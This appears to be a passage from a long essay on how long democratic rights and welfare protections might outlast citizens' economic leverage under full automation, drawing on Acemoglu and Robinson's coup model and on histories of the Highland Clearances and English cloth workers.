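# How long democratic institutions would protect citizens after automation removes their economic leverage

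## Why a protection can outlast the power that won it

Elections, independent courts and public pensions give ordinary people some protection against those who govern them and those who own most of the wealth. Most of these institutions are young. States have existed for about five thousand years, but very few let their subjects choose a government until roughly the last two centuries. Mass democracy spread in that period, when governments and employers needed large numbers of people to run factories, fill armies and pay taxes, and those people could win concessions by refusing. Artificial intelligence may end that need. Under *full automation*, when machines can do nearly all economically valuable work more cheaply than people, a government could fund and defend itself without most of its citizens.

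If automation removed citizens' economic leverage, their votes, courts and benefits might disappear at once, shrink over decades, or last indefinitely. A protection that takes fifty years to fail gives people time to find another way to protect themselves, while one that fails in five may be gone before they agree on what to do. Nobody has lived under full automation, so the best evidence comes from older cases in which a group lost its usefulness to the powerful but kept its rights for a while.

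### Leverage, backing and lag

*Leverage* is a group's ability to hurt those in power by withholding work, military service, taxes, votes or obedience. Dockers who can close a port have considerable leverage. An *inherited protection* is a right, court, assembly or benefit that dates from a time when a group had leverage and remains after that leverage has shrunk. Its *material backing* is whatever would hurt those in power if they broke it: the group's remaining leverage, its money, or an outside enforcer such as a national government willing to send troops. A group with no leverage of its own can therefore still have a well-backed right for as long as an outsider is willing to enforce it.

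Formal power is what the law gives a group, while actual power comes from numbers, wealth, arms or organisation, whatever the law says. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Acemoglu and Robinson draw much the same distinction between *de jure* and *de facto* power. Their example of *de jure* power is the British Labour Party, which governed at the time because voters had elected it, not because it could outfight its rivals.

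The *lag* is the time between a group's loss of leverage and the loss of the protection in practice. A protection can end in four ways, and only the first, *repeal*, leaves a clear date. Parliament can repeal a state pension by abolishing it. In *non-enforcement*, the law stays in place, but the pension office stops processing claims and judges decline to hear complaints. *Drift* happens when the law sets the pension as a sum of money and nobody raises it; inflation of 3 per cent a year will halve its worth in under 24 years. In *capture*, a ruling party fills the appeals tribunal with its own people, so that the tribunal keeps its name but the party's opponents always lose. *Restoration* is the later recovery of a protection that had lapsed in practice.

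### Democracy as a promise the rich cannot take back

Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation of why a right might outlast the leverage behind it begins with the rarity of revolts. They imagine a society with a small rich elite and a poorer majority. Most of the time the elite governs as it likes, because rebellion is hard to organise and dangerous for anyone who joins early. Occasionally a war, a harvest failure or a depression gives the majority a brief chance to bring the regime down.

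The elite can respond by handing out money, but both sides know that the threat will soon pass and that the elite can then stop paying, so a promise to keep paying is worth little. Repression may work, though it can bring greater losses than the elite is willing to bear. The remaining option is to extend the vote. Poorer voters will then choose taxes each year, possibly for generations after the threat has passed, and the elite can no longer go back on its word simply by changing its mind.

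Acemoglu and Robinson find this reasoning in J. R. Stephens, a speaker for the Chartists, the British workers' movement that campaigned for the vote in the 1830s and 1840s. Stephens defended universal suffrage as a way for working men to get a good coat, a good roof and a good dinner. If they had asked for these things directly, they might have got them only once, whereas the vote could help them keep getting them.

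On this theory, votes are worth having because leverage comes and goes. A majority that could threaten revolt every day could get what it wanted that way and would not need elections. A democracy whose citizens can no longer revolt is therefore an ordinary democracy, and losing that threat does not end it. People who expect to lose their leverage, for example to automation, also have the strongest reason to turn it into law while they still have it.

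Acemoglu and Robinson define an institution partly by its durability, meaning that it will probably still be there tomorrow, but the historical record is mixed. Britain widened the vote in steps from 1832 to 1928 and never reversed one. Argentina made universal male suffrage effective in 1912, lost it to a coup in 1930, and then moved in and out of democracy until 1983. Their earlier article, *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), sets out to explain this contrast by how much the rich would lose if they took power back.

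### When the rich put up with being outvoted

In the simplest version of the model, the majority votes for a tax at one flat rate on all incomes and divides the proceeds equally among everybody, rich people included. The elite can accept this or stage a coup. A coup ends the tax, but the turmoil destroys part of everyone's income. Let *d* be the elite's share of the population, *s* its share of national income, *t* the tax rate, and *c* the fraction of income that a coup would destroy. Leaving aside the waste that taxation causes, the elite tolerates the tax as long as

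c ≥ t × (1 − d/s)

The right-hand side is the fraction of the elite's income lost to redistribution. It is less than *t* because the elite gets some of the tax back through the equal payment. Two invented societies, each with an average income of 100, show the arithmetic.

| | Moderately unequal | Extremely unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Elite share of population (d) | 10% | 1% |
| Elite share of income (s) | 40% | 80% |
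| Tax rate (t) | 30% | 50% |
| Average income of an elite member | 400 | 8,000 |
| Tax paid | 120 | 4,000 |
| Equal payment received | 30 | 50 |
| Net loss | 90 | 3,950 |
| Share of income a coup must destroy to deter the elite | 22.5% | about 49% |

If a coup wrecked a quarter of the economy, the rich in the first society would lose more than they gained, while those in the second would gain twice as much as they lost.

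The full condition in Acemoglu and Robinson has one more term, (d/s) × C(t), where C(t) is the share of national income lost through tax collection and weaker incentives to work and invest. Leaving it out makes little difference here. If taxation wasted 5 per cent of national income, the first threshold would rise from 22.5 to 23.75 per cent and the second by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

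One of the more important simplifications is that the formula covers a single period, while a successful coup frees the rich from the tax for as long as the new regime lasts. In the longer version of the model, Acemoglu and Robinson divide the threshold by 1 − β(1 − q), where β is the weight that people put on the next period compared with the present one and q is the chance in each period that the threat of revolt returns. Suppose β is 0.9 and q is one in four. The first society's threshold then rises to about 69 per cent of one period's income. If the threat never returns, the threshold rises to 225 per cent, which is more than any coup can destroy. Leverage therefore matters even in a settled democracy, because the rich gain little from a coup if the population could soon force elections back.

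When the cost of a coup falls below the threshold, the majority can still try to prevent one by offering to tax less. The rich will doubt the offer, since voters may raise the tax again once the danger has passed, but a partly believable offer is sometimes enough. If it has an even chance of holding, the first society can prevent any coup that would destroy at least 11.25 per cent of income. Acemoglu and Robinson call such a democracy semiconsolidated and cite El Salvador in the 1990s. According to the political scientist Leonard Wantchekon, parties that represented the majority there offered voters less redistribution for fear of provoking a coup, so the benefits shrank while elections continued. This may be the most useful part of the model for understanding how protections fade, because it allows for loss without any break in the constitution.

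If the payments go only to the poor, the first threshold rises from 22.5 to 30 per cent, because the elite gets nothing back and its loss equals the whole tax rate. The army is not a separate actor in the model and is assumed to act for the elite. Acemoglu and Robinson list this among their main omissions, since real armies often step in for reasons of their own.

We can use the condition to judge whether the rich would gain from breaking a protection, but not to predict how many years they would take to notice, organise and act.

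### How automation could move both sides

Full automation could raise the cost needed to deter a coup. If wages collapse and income flows to the owners of machines, *s* rises, and *d* falls if few people own the machines. The tax rate would probably rise too, because in the model poorer voters want higher taxes when their society is more unequal. The simplest cost curve that fits Acemoglu and Robinson's assumptions sets the waste from taxation at half the square of the tax rate. With that curve, the majority would vote for a tax of about 33 per cent in the first society and about 80 per cent in the second, and the thresholds for deterring a coup would be 26 and 79 per cent. Finally, *q* would fall if a government could put down unrest with machines that do not desert.

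Meanwhile, the actual damage from a coup could shrink. Part of that damage comes from people who stop cooperating, as when workers strike, skilled staff emigrate, or suppliers stop trusting contracts. Owners who don't need any of these people have less to lose from offending them.

The first of two reasons to hesitate comes from the same book. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that coups do more harm to factories than to farmland, because industry depends on complex networks of buyers, suppliers and skills, and that industrial elites are therefore more willing to accept democracy than landowners are. An automated economy, with its chip plants and power grids, would be highly industrial and might be easy to wreck. It is hard to say how much of that fragility would remain once machines had replaced the people in those networks. Sabotage, foreign sanctions and quarrels among the owners could still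 be expensive, but none of these would give ordinary citizens much bargaining power.

Growth is the other reason a protection can outlast the power that won it. Suppose average income rises tenfold and voters ask only for the same payment of 30 as before. A tax of 3 per cent would now fund it, and even in the extremely unequal society, a coup that destroyed only about 3 per cent of income would not be worthwhile. This effect depends on whether voters want a fixed standard of living or a fixed share of income, and in the model they vote for a share.

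In 2006, Acemoglu and Robinson were optimistic about democracy's future, partly because education and skill were becoming more important relative to land and machinery, which narrowed the gap between elites and citizens. Full automation would reverse that trend. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) wrote that companies and governments were developing AI in ways that gave them more power over workers and citizens. He attributed this danger to choices about how AI is developed and used, which regulation could change, rather than to the nature of the technology.

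### Garfinkel's valley

In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), the researcher Ben Garfinkel makes the pessimistic case, which begins with how short the record is. Democracy has been spreading for only two centuries, after five thousand years in which most states were autocratic, and trends of that length have reversed before. Democracy in ancient Greece lasted a few hundred years, and European witch-hunting took off in the sixteenth century and had nearly disappeared by the early eighteenth.

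The second half of the essay borrows Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that industrialization gave elites more reason to accept democracy. In a farming society the rich own land, which a popular government can seize and divide without much loss of output, so they have good reason to fear voters. Factory owners have less to fear, because factories are harder to divide and their owners can threaten to build elsewhere. They also benefit from public spending, since they need workers who can read. Refusing democracy is riskier for them too, because unrest is a greater threat when crowds gather easily in cities, mass armies put weapons in the hands of common people, and a stoppage in one place spreads along the supply chain.

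In Garfinkel's account, automation would undo both changes. Most people would live on welfare payments, and the few who lived on investments would gain nothing from schooling the rest. Strikes and draft resistance would lose their force. Democracy would then have been able to grow only in the short period between industrialisation and automation. Later writing on AI, including *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse*, develops similar reasoning. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI output, compares the result to a *rentier state*, one funded mainly by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on its people's work.

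The historical half of Garfinkel's case is weaker than the economic half. A handful of reversed trends shows that reversals happen, but not how often, and Garfinkel concedes that some trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted well over a thousand years. Studies of modern democracies are also more reassuring. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) reviews the century from 1920 to 2019 and finds that economic development has sustained competition between parties, and that democracies whose leaders weakened the checks on themselves have survived more often than they have broken down. Treisman (2021) estimates that the risk of breakdown in the United States is extremely low, far lower than in any democracy that has failed. Yet these findings come from countries whose wealth depended on their people's work. *Why Democracies Survive* itself says that new autocracies are unlikely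 "absent permissive material conditions". Full automation might create those conditions, and we cannot rule that out from a record that includes no automated economy.

Garfinkel thinks democracy will probably decline over several centuries. This forecast covers only the direction of change, so it is compatible with almost any lag between citizens losing their economic leverage and losing their protections.

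### A thin veneer or a thick one

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht comes closer to addressing the question of timing in *AI & Jobs*. He thinks full automation is unlikely in the foreseeable future, but he sorts opinion about it into three camps, which differ mainly over what sustains institutions.

People in the first camp think elections and welfare depend on citizens' leverage. In their view, workers got their rights because they could strike or rebel, and will lose them when they can't. Leicht applies this view to some popular ideas for avoiding that loss. Consumers have no leverage over the owners if their spending money comes from welfare, because a government can stop the payments and let others do the consuming. Giving every citizen a share of computing power doesn't help either, because whoever can ignore citizens can also take the share away. If this view is right, the protections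 should disappear soon after the leverage does.

The second camp believes in what Leicht calls deep utopia. Leicht's example is Mechanize, a company that argues for automating all jobs. This camp argues that rich societies have given away a growing share of their wealth for centuries, and that AI will make a decent life so cheap that supporting everybody will cost very little. Leicht agrees that the trend is real. It continued even while armies became smaller and more technical, which should have weakened the public's bargaining power. Leicht is less convinced that a decent life will become cheap. As societies get richer, goods improve and become more expensive, and the cheaper versions disappear. Nobody today sells the life of a medieval peasant, though it would cost very little. Some services also stay expensive because they depend on human time.

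Leicht's own position is the thick veneer, in which laws, tax offices and habits of giving would carry on for quite some time after full automation, perhaps well enough that little seemed wrong. They would then decay because people would no longer share the experience that sustains them. People accept welfare partly because most of them work, run similar risks and can picture themselves in need. A small class of owners who had never shared those risks might come to see everyone else as freeloaders and cut their welfare. By then the majority could no longer win anything back through strikes or boycotts. Leicht therefore thinks even optimists have reason to be cautious, since the warning signs would come late.

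The evidence for the last stage is thin. Leicht cites the cuts to USAID, the American foreign aid agency, as a sign that rich countries will stop paying even small sums that do a lot of good. But the people who lost that aid lived abroad and had no vote in American elections, so their case shows what happens to charity when its recipients have neither leverage nor formal power. Citizens after automation would still have the vote, at least at first, and the three camps disagree about how much a vote is worth by itself. Leicht also doesn't say how long "quite some time" is, and the essay is as consistent with ten years as with a hundred.

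### What to ask of the past

Asking the same questions about each past case can narrow that range: what leverage the group lost and when, what protection remained at that point, and who or what still backed it. The date is often unclear because a trade mechanises over decades, and a lag measured from the first machine will look much longer than one measured from the last successful strike. If a right survived because a distant government kept enforcing it, the case is poor evidence that rights survive by themselves.

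The next question is how long the protection then worked in practice. The statute book is a misleading guide to this, so the test is whether people actually voted, won their cases or drew their benefits. It also matters whether the protection ended through repeal, non-enforcement, drift or capture, because that affects how much warning people had. The last question is whether the protection ever came back. Under the thick-veneer view it should not, unless the group found new leverage or somebody else used theirs on its behalf.

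## Highland tenants after clan chiefs stopped needing soldiers

Until the middle of the eighteenth century, the power of a clan chief in the Scottish Highlands depended partly on how many armed men he could raise. Tacksmen, usually his relatives, leased large areas of clan land from him and sublet most of it to ordinary farmers. Cregeen's *The Tacksmen and their Successors* describes leases on the Argyll family's island estates that required a tacksman to supply every tenant and inhabitant for lawful expeditions whenever Argyll asked. The small tenants who served held a share of a farm from year to year, without a written lease.

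Highland tenants had a customary claim to their land based on *dùthchas*, a Gaelic word for the ties of kinship and inheritance that bind people to a place. Families who had long lived on clan land and fought for its chief expected to go on living there. Scots law never recognised this claim, and a landlord could end a tenancy by serving a notice of removal. The claim therefore held only as long as a chief wanted the tenants' services or felt bound to them, or they could defend it themselves.

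Cregeen's account shows how much that last condition mattered. In the late seventeenth century the earls of Argyll, who were Campbells, took over the lands of the defeated MacLeans. On the island of Mull, Campbell tacksmen cleared out MacLean tenants and settled their own people within a decade or two. In Morvern, on the mainland opposite, the Camerons met the newcomers with arson, threats and the maiming of cattle, and in 1717 they robbed the tacksman of a year's rents. He eventually sublet the land to the Camerons.

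### From Culloden to the sheep

In 1745 several clans joined a rising to put the exiled Stuart family back on the British throne, and in April 1746 the government's army destroyed their forces at Culloden. Over the next year Parliament banned weapons and Highland dress, ended landholding in return for military service, and abolished the chiefs' hereditary courts. Clyde (1990), in *The Rehabilitation of the Highlander, 1745-1830*, thinks the loss of the courts made little difference, because a chief's authority was personal, not legal. But chiefs could no longer hope to gain anything by leading their tenants against a neighbour or the Crown, so the tenants lost their value as a private army.

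On some Highland estates, tenants were losing their leverage well before Culloden, the conventional date for that loss. Their value as soldiers had been shrinking for some time. The last battle between clans took place in 1688, according to *Military Recruiting in the Scottish Highlands 1739-1815* (Mackillop, 1995), and much of the region saw no pitched battle between 1715 and 1745. Historians commonly say that chiefs began to turn into landlords in the early 1600s, when the Crown started making island chiefs account for their conduct in Edinburgh and many ran up debts that only higher rents could pay. In 1669 the head of the Argyll family and his son removed sixty small tenants from some of their islands without offering them anywhere to go. In 1737 the second Duke of Argyll ended the great tacksmen's hold on the island estates and let the farms directly to tenants who bid for them.

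For a generation afterwards, most landlords had little to gain from clearing their land, since nobody else would pay much for it. That changed when wool prices rose steeply from the 1770s and farmers from the south, who had more profitable breeds of sheep, began bidding for Highland grazing. *Debating the Highland Clearances* (Richards 2007) puts the number of sheep in Argyll at almost none in 1760 and 278,000 by 1800. In parts of Sutherland, some rents rose by 400 per cent. A large sheep farm employed few people, and in winter its flocks needed the sheltered low ground where the tenants grew their food.

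Commercial sheep farming entered the southern Highlands in the 1750s, reached the Great Glen by about 1790 and arrived in the far north-west by the 1810s. Removals of tenants followed the same route, with the first great surge in the 1780s. In 1792 farmers in Easter Ross tried to drive the sheep out of the northern Highlands, but the attempt collapsed when troops appeared.

### How many people, and how fast

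The Highland Clearances were largest in Sutherland, where one family owned more than a million acres. Donald MacLeod, who later wrote a furious memoir of the removals, dated the start of general clearing there to 1807, when the estate removed about 90 families from two parishes. The largest removals came between 1812 and 1821. According to Richards, the estate planned to move most of 15,000 people out of the inland valleys, which would become sheep farms, and into new fishing settlements on the coast. The owners spent heavily on the scheme and believed it would benefit everyone, but few of the people they moved had any say in it.

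Before about 1820, landlords who evicted tenants usually offered them other land, though it was often poor. Later evictions were harsher in that many landlords wanted the tenants off their estates entirely. The potato crop failed in 1846 and famine conditions lasted until 1851, which gave landlords who had been paying for relief a new reason to reduce the number of people on their estates. Landlords cleared the islands of Ulva and Gometra almost completely between 1846 and 1851. Violent evictions continued into the mid-1850s, but by then newspapers were covering them in detail, and after 1855 few landlords were willing to face the publicity.

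There is no reliable total for the number of people displaced. Estimates given by the public heritage body Historic Environment Scotland range from 70,000 to more than 150,000. Richards says we do not know how many people landlords directly cleared, and warns against treating every departure as an eviction. Many people left because they were poor or because wages were better elsewhere, while many of those evicted stayed in the region. The population of the Highlands kept growing until 1851, through the worst of the Sutherland removals.

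Historians also disagree about how violent the evictions were. In *Jim Hunter reflects on the 200 year anniversary of the trial*, Hunter writes that people died because of the methods Patrick Sellar used to clear part of Strathnaver in 1814. Sellar, the Sutherland estate manager, was clearing the land to make a sheep farm for himself. A court in Inverness acquitted him of culpable homicide in 1816. Richards accepts that some evicting officers behaved atrociously, but finds it difficult to attribute even one death directly to them.

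### Sons for land

The first large evictions in Sutherland came 61 years after Culloden. For at least part of that time, tenants were still useful to their landlords because the British state wanted soldiers and paid landlords to find them. The delay therefore doesn't show that a custom no court would enforce protected tenants for 61 years after they stopped being useful.

Mackillop describes recruiting as a business. A landlord who raised a regiment gained officers' commissions for the family, government income and influence in London. Ministers still believed in the military power of the clans long after clanship had decayed, and the landlords saw no reason to correct them. Landlords got recruits by offering tenants land in exchange for sons. In the 1790s, a Highland family that gave up a son typically got a lease of three to seven years, whereas mass armies elsewhere would help ordinary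 men win the vote.

These bargains held back sheep farming on at least four large estates.

| Estate | What the landlord did | Cost or duration |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon (Lochaber) | Refused to let farms to Lowland sheep farmers in 1777, with recruiting in prospect | A local critic put the loss at nearly £1,000 a year in 1790 |
| Seaforth (Lochalsh) | Gave seven-year leases in 1794 to tenants who had supplied recruits | Rents of £1,299, against an estimated value of £1,800 |
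| Glengarry | Offered to let tenants stay in 1801 so as to keep the estate's military capacity | Rents 10 per cent below what sheep farmers offered |
| Sutherland | Gave seven-year leases to families with sons in the 93rd Regiment | No large evictions until 1807, seven years after the regiment was raised |

The Lochalsh valuation may be too high, since the estate was trying to impress a buyer. Even so, the landlords were giving up rent for men they expected to recruit as soldiers. The historian Tom Devine also found that recruiting slowed the spread of sheep in central Inverness-shire in the 1790s.

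Tenants knew they had leverage. In 1795, 71 men on the Lochbuie estate on Mull refused to supply recruits and said they would give up their farms instead. Losing them all at once would have badly damaged the estate's income, and tenants were still on those farms in 1804. Landlords could also make threats. When the Sutherland tenants joined together to refuse recruits in 1799, the estate's manager casually mentioned sheep farming, and the tenants became more willing to enlist.

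Mackillop believes landlords usually honoured the leases, so the popular story that they betrayed their soldiers is partly a distortion. They were less reliable about keeping vaguer or longer-term promises. In 1778 Lord Macdonald promised in writing that recruits or their families could keep their farms for life if they paid the rent. He never evicted them from the estate, but he moved them off the land for which they had given men.

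This form of leverage faded before the wars with France ended in 1815. From 1797 the government turned towards compulsory recruitment, which took away much of the landlords' profit, and in November 1802 the Sutherland estate forbade any more promises of land. In 1813 the people of Kildonan, an inland valley, reminded the estate that they had supplied men for the 93rd Regiment and said that their brothers and sons were fighting Napoleon, but the estate still cleared the valley.

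Kelp kept tenants useful for longer in the islands and along the west coast. Workers cut seaweed and burned it to make an ingredient of soap and glass, and by the early nineteenth century the trade employed 60,000 people in Scotland, according to Historic Environment Scotland. Landlords who profited from this work wanted more tenants, and many opposed emigration. When prices fell after the war, the workers became less valuable to landlords. The owner of Arran had always opposed emigration, but after the kelp and cattle trades declined in the 1820s, the estate removed 1,500 people, a fifth of the island's population, in 1828 and 1829.

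Neither kelp work nor army service protected everyone, or guaranteed that people could stay where they already lived. Kelp workers often had crofts, small coastal holdings too poor to support a family by farming alone. Dividing the low ground into crofts sometimes freed the hill pasture above it for sheep. Recruiting tended to reward families who had held little or no land before, and landlords made room for them by dividing or taking established tenants' farms. On the Macdonald estate in Skye, army service decided who held all or part of at least 63 of the 179 farms.

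Most of the 61 years can therefore be explained without custom. Until about the 1770s, landlords had no other use for the land that was much better. For the next thirty years many of them wanted recruits, and in Sutherland the recruits' leases cover the years between the last promises and the first large evictions. Dùthchas may have made landlords more reluctant to evict, and it probably helps to explain why so many at first offered tenants other land. But landlords also expected resettled tenants to earn them money from fishing and kelp, so these offers are weak evidence that they felt bound by the old obligation.

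### Landlords who held back

Some landlords did keep tenants at their own expense. John Mackenzie, a physician who helped run the Gairloch estate in the north-west, tried in the 1840s to make crofts profitable by introducing the intensive methods of small Belgian farms. The experiment failed and left the estate close to bankruptcy. According to his biographer, replacing the hundreds of crofters with three or four sheep farmers would have at least doubled the family's income.

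In 1819 David Stewart of Garth, a soldier and writer, urged other landowners not to drive out their people. Two years later he inherited estates in Perthshire and found them deep in debt and dependent on profits from slave plantations in the Caribbean. By 1824 he was encouraging his own tenants to emigrate. On Harris, Lord Dunmore had paid for famine relief with little hope of recovering even a third of the cost. But his one profitable tenant, a sheep farmer, refused to renew the lease without the land at Borve, and Dunmore gave the people living there three years' notice to leave.

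Money was the main constraint on these landlords. Debts grew, prices fell after 1815, and many old families sold to buyers who had no obligations to the tenants. Houston (1986) reports the historian Eric Hobsbawm's argument that change came only when land passed to people prepared to carry it out, largely through hired managers. Sutherland fits his point about managers better than his point about new owners, since the countess had inherited the estate. The Highland case somewhat resembles Leicht's thick veneer, in which a habit of generosity decays as owners lose touch with the people it supports. But Highland owners could stop being generous while they were still sympathetic, because generosity had become too expensive.

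People still argue bitterly over whether greed or circumstance drove the clearances. Historic Environment Scotland blames wealthy owners' pursuit of money. Richards gives more weight to Britain's growing demand for wool and meat, a rising population and the region's poverty, and notes that people eventually left almost every estate, whatever its owner did. Devine and others have found comparable removals in the Scottish Lowlands, where few tenants had ever been valued as a chief's soldiers. This suggests that profit was the main motive for the evictions, and that the end of clan warfare mattered because it removed a reason for chiefs to keep their tenants.

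### The crofters get their security

Tenants resisted throughout, often with women in the front line. Richards counts at least fifty confrontations, most of which only delayed an eviction. But in Coigach, on the north-west coast, tenants repeatedly drove off the officers who came to serve eviction notices in 1852 and 1853, and the landlord gave up rather than accept the disgrace of calling in troops.

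By the early 1880s crofters had better communications, allies outside the Highlands and a common programme. Protests on Skye grew into the Crofters' War, and in 1883 the government appointed a commission under Lord Napier to investigate. Witnesses told it that families had given sons to the army in return for land and then lost the land. Mackillop argues that the commissioners welcomed this evidence because a Liberal government needed a respectable reason to interfere with private property. Highlanders were no longer vital to army recruiting, but their past service still strengthened their moral case.

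The crofters also gained new leverage in 1884, when Parliament extended the vote to most male householders in the countryside. At the 1885 election, four Highland counties chose candidates who stood for the crofters' cause. The Crofters Act of 1886 protected crofters from eviction if they met conditions such as paying the rent, and it set up a body that could fix fair rents and deal with arrears. Something close to dùthchas now had the force of law, 140 years after Culloden and 79 years after the first large evictions in Sutherland. But the Act protected only the crofts that people still held. It did not return the valleys their grandparents had lost, and the population of the Highlands continued to fall.

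## Two mechanised trades: English cloth workers and American coal miners

English cloth workers had statutes to protect them, whereas Highland tenants had only a custom that no court would enforce until 1886. When machines threatened the cloth trade around 1800, Acts of Parliament from the sixteenth century still banned one of the machines, restricted who could do the work and required magistrates to set wages. Workers tried to revive these laws in 1802, but Parliament had repealed them by 1814.

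American coal miners fared better. In 1950 their union accepted machines that would take most of its members' jobs, in return for a payment on every ton of coal to fund pensions and health care. The money ran short more than once, but in 2019 Congress agreed to support the pensions out of general taxation.

### Tudor laws on machines, training and wages

Woollen cloth comes off the loom rough. Workers called croppers or shearmen smoothed it by brushing up the loose fibres and cutting them level with heavy hand shears. The gig mill mechanised the brushing with a revolving drum covered in teasels, which are prickly plant heads, and the shearing frame later mechanised the cutting.

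Parliament banned gig mills in 1552. An Act of 1555 limited the number of looms in one building, which made it hard to gather weavers in a factory. The Statute of Artificers of 1563 made a seven-year apprenticeship compulsory for every trade that existed at the time and required magistrates to set wages each year. These rates were at first maximums, but a law of 1604 penalised clothiers, the employers who organised the trade, for paying less than the set rate.

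Tudor governments introduced these laws because they wanted good cloth, orderly towns and enough farm labour, not because cloth workers had forced Parliament to pass them. Snell (2012), in *The decline of apprenticeship*, points out that the Statute of Artificers reserved profitable trades for masters' children and people with some property. The laws are therefore an imperfect example of an inherited protection, although by 1800 many workers regarded them as theirs.

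Officials had enforced the laws against gig mills unevenly. According to British History Online's *Textile industries since 1550*, the mills never completely disappeared, and in the early eighteenth century clothiers in Wiltshire and Gloucestershire used them on coarse white cloth. But when a wealthy clothier tried to set one up at Horningsham in Wiltshire in 1767, a mob quickly destroyed it. In places like Horningsham, the threat of a riot probably did more than the statute to keep gig mills out.

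The wage laws were weaker still. During riots in 1756 and 1757, Gloucestershire weavers demanded that magistrates set their wages, and Parliament passed a new Act for three counties. The Gloucestershire magistrates set wage rates, those in Somerset decided that doing so was impossible, and those in Wiltshire ignored the Act. Parliament repealed it the following year.

Judges had meanwhile made many exceptions to the apprenticeship rules. They decided, for example, that a fruit seller needed an apprenticeship but a gardener did not. One employer told a parliamentary inquiry of 1802–3 that enforcing the rules would put nine-tenths of the weavers out of work, according to William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*. The employer had reason to exaggerate, but few people seem to have disputed that many weavers had never served a legal apprenticeship. Full enforcement would therefore have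 hurt a large part of the workforce as well as the employers.

### Suspended one year at a time

In the 1790s Gloucestershire clothiers began using gig mills on fine cloth, and their workers did not interfere. Wiltshire clothiers, who were losing trade to them, followed their example after 1801. In 1802 the Wiltshire clothworkers fought back by legal and illegal means, while the weavers began a separate campaign to enforce the old statutes. The workers had considerable local sympathy. British History Online reports that Wiltshire's magistrates and public were not keen to help the clothiers, and that some small manufacturers feared the machines would favour their richer competitors.

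The employers asked Parliament for help, and in July 1803 it suspended the woollen laws for a year, then renewed the suspension every session. Henry Lascelles, a Member of Parliament (MP) for Yorkshire, later said that workers had begun several prosecutions under "obsolete statutes" and that the suspension was meant to stop them (Hansard, 14 March 1806). The ban on gig mills had been law for 250 years while hardly anybody used it, but Parliament suspended it about a year after workers began seriously trying to enforce it.

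Because each suspension of the laws was temporary, it was difficult to challenge. In a petition to the Commons, printed in Hansard's report for 13 February 1806, Gloucestershire weavers said they had not opposed the first suspension because the employers had promised a general revision of the laws in the next session. The revision never came. Each year, the weavers said, the employers waited until the session was nearly over and then asked for another suspension because there was no time to investigate. In the Lords, a lawyer began to speak for some clothiers who had petitioned about the latest bill, but the committee stopped him because the bill merely continued the previous year's Act, according to Hansard's report for 19 March 1806.

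The House of Commons' *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* (1806) praises Yorkshire's small master clothiers, who worked at home with their families and a few hired men. Many of them wanted to keep the limit on looms and the apprenticeship rules because they feared that factories would ruin them. The committee thought this fear was groundless for the time being. The factories around Leeds, Halifax and Huddersfield made at most 8,000 pieces of cloth a year, less than 2 per cent of the more than 466,000 pieces made in the district in 1805. But the committee said that even if merchants had been building factories everywhere, this would not by itself have justified stopping them by law, because everyone had a right to use their capital as they wished, provided they did not infringe the rights of others.

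The forecast was wrong, since factories eventually replaced the domestic clothiers. But it was reasonable given the figures for 1805, and it made repeal look harmless.

Some people in the cloth trade could vote, and they punished Lascelles for his views on wool. County voters had to own freehold land worth at least 40 shillings a year, which excluded most wage earners but not every small master. Lascelles withdrew from the 1806 election because he expected to lose, according to *Yorkshire 1807*, from the ECPPEC research project on elections of the period. He stood again in 1807 and lost by 187 votes to Lord Milton, whom many in the West Riding cloth trade supported. Milton had promised only to be impartial between merchants and manufacturers, not to save the old laws. Two years later, the *Woollen Manufacture Act 1809* repealed them.

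### Breaking frames

The croppers lost their legal protection before machines had made them dispensable. A few shearing frames were already in use near Huddersfield, but Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, finds that other Yorkshire manufacturers began to install them in numbers only from 1809. In Trowbridge, Wiltshire, the frames spread rapidly only after 1816, and some clothiers still finished cloth by hand after 1840. At the time of the repeal, most manufacturers still needed skilled croppers and had reason to fear them, but this did not give the croppers leverage over Parliament.

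The Luddite movement followed in 1811 and 1812. Its members broke machines in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. It began among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire, who objected mainly to falling pay and to cheap stockings that employers cut from wide pieces of cloth and sewed together. The knitters believed this practice broke a charter of Charles II, which they read as allowing them to destroy the frames used for it.

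Frame-breaking worked for short periods. After attacks in March 1811, Nottingham's hosiers, the merchants who employed the knitters, recommended that everyone in the trade pay the old prices for properly made stockings. The agreement seems to have held over the summer and then broke down as trade worsened. More attacks led to another agreement in November, but many hosiers ignored it. The knitters, like the Chartists who later campaigned for the vote, wanted an Act of Parliament partly because they could not keep making threats forever.

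In Yorkshire the croppers attacked shearing frames from February 1812. By early April, most small workshops near Huddersfield that had installed the frames had taken them down or had them smashed. But at the large Rawfolds mill, William Cartwright and a group of soldiers fired on the attackers from behind stone defences and drove them off, fatally wounding two. Small workshops could not compete for long while mills like Cartwright's kept their machines. Later in April somebody shot and killed another mill owner, William Horsfall, and attacks on machinery gave way to raids for guns.

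The government had already decided to raise the penalty for breaking stocking or lace frames from transportation, which meant forced exile overseas, to death. On 27 February 1812, according to Hansard, the poet Byron reminded the Lords that the people they called a mob were also the people "that man your navy, and recruit your army". Britain was fighting Napoleon and badly needed soldiers and sailors, but it could recruit them from any trade. The knitters had no way to withhold the country's recruits, so ministers lost little by offending them.

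The new law took effect in March 1812, and the threat of hanging helped quieten the East Midlands. Randall writes that the law failed as a way of convicting people, and Nottingham's town clerk had predicted this. Informers had told the clerk they would stop helping if their evidence could get someone hanged. In December 1813 the UK Parliament's *Frame Breaking Act* replaced the death penalty with transportation for between seven years and life. Yorkshire's croppers fell under other laws, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men for crimes that included Horsfall's murder and the attack on Rawfolds.

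### The end of the Statute of Artificers

After violence failed, the Nottinghamshire knitters raised money and sent delegates to London with a bill to regulate their trade. A parliamentary committee heard their case, and for a while they were hopeful. Opponents weakened the bill, and in July 1812 the Lords rejected it. Lord Sidmouth, the new home secretary, told the House he hoped nobody would propose such a principle again.

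Cotton weavers tried to use the wage clauses. In Scotland, after long and expensive proceedings, they persuaded the country's highest civil court to recognise a list of rates as legal, but magistrates refused to enforce it. In England, weavers asked only that magistrates apply the existing law, and Parliament repealed the wage clauses in 1813. Cunningham thinks the weavers had good reason to be angry, since theirs was the conservative position.

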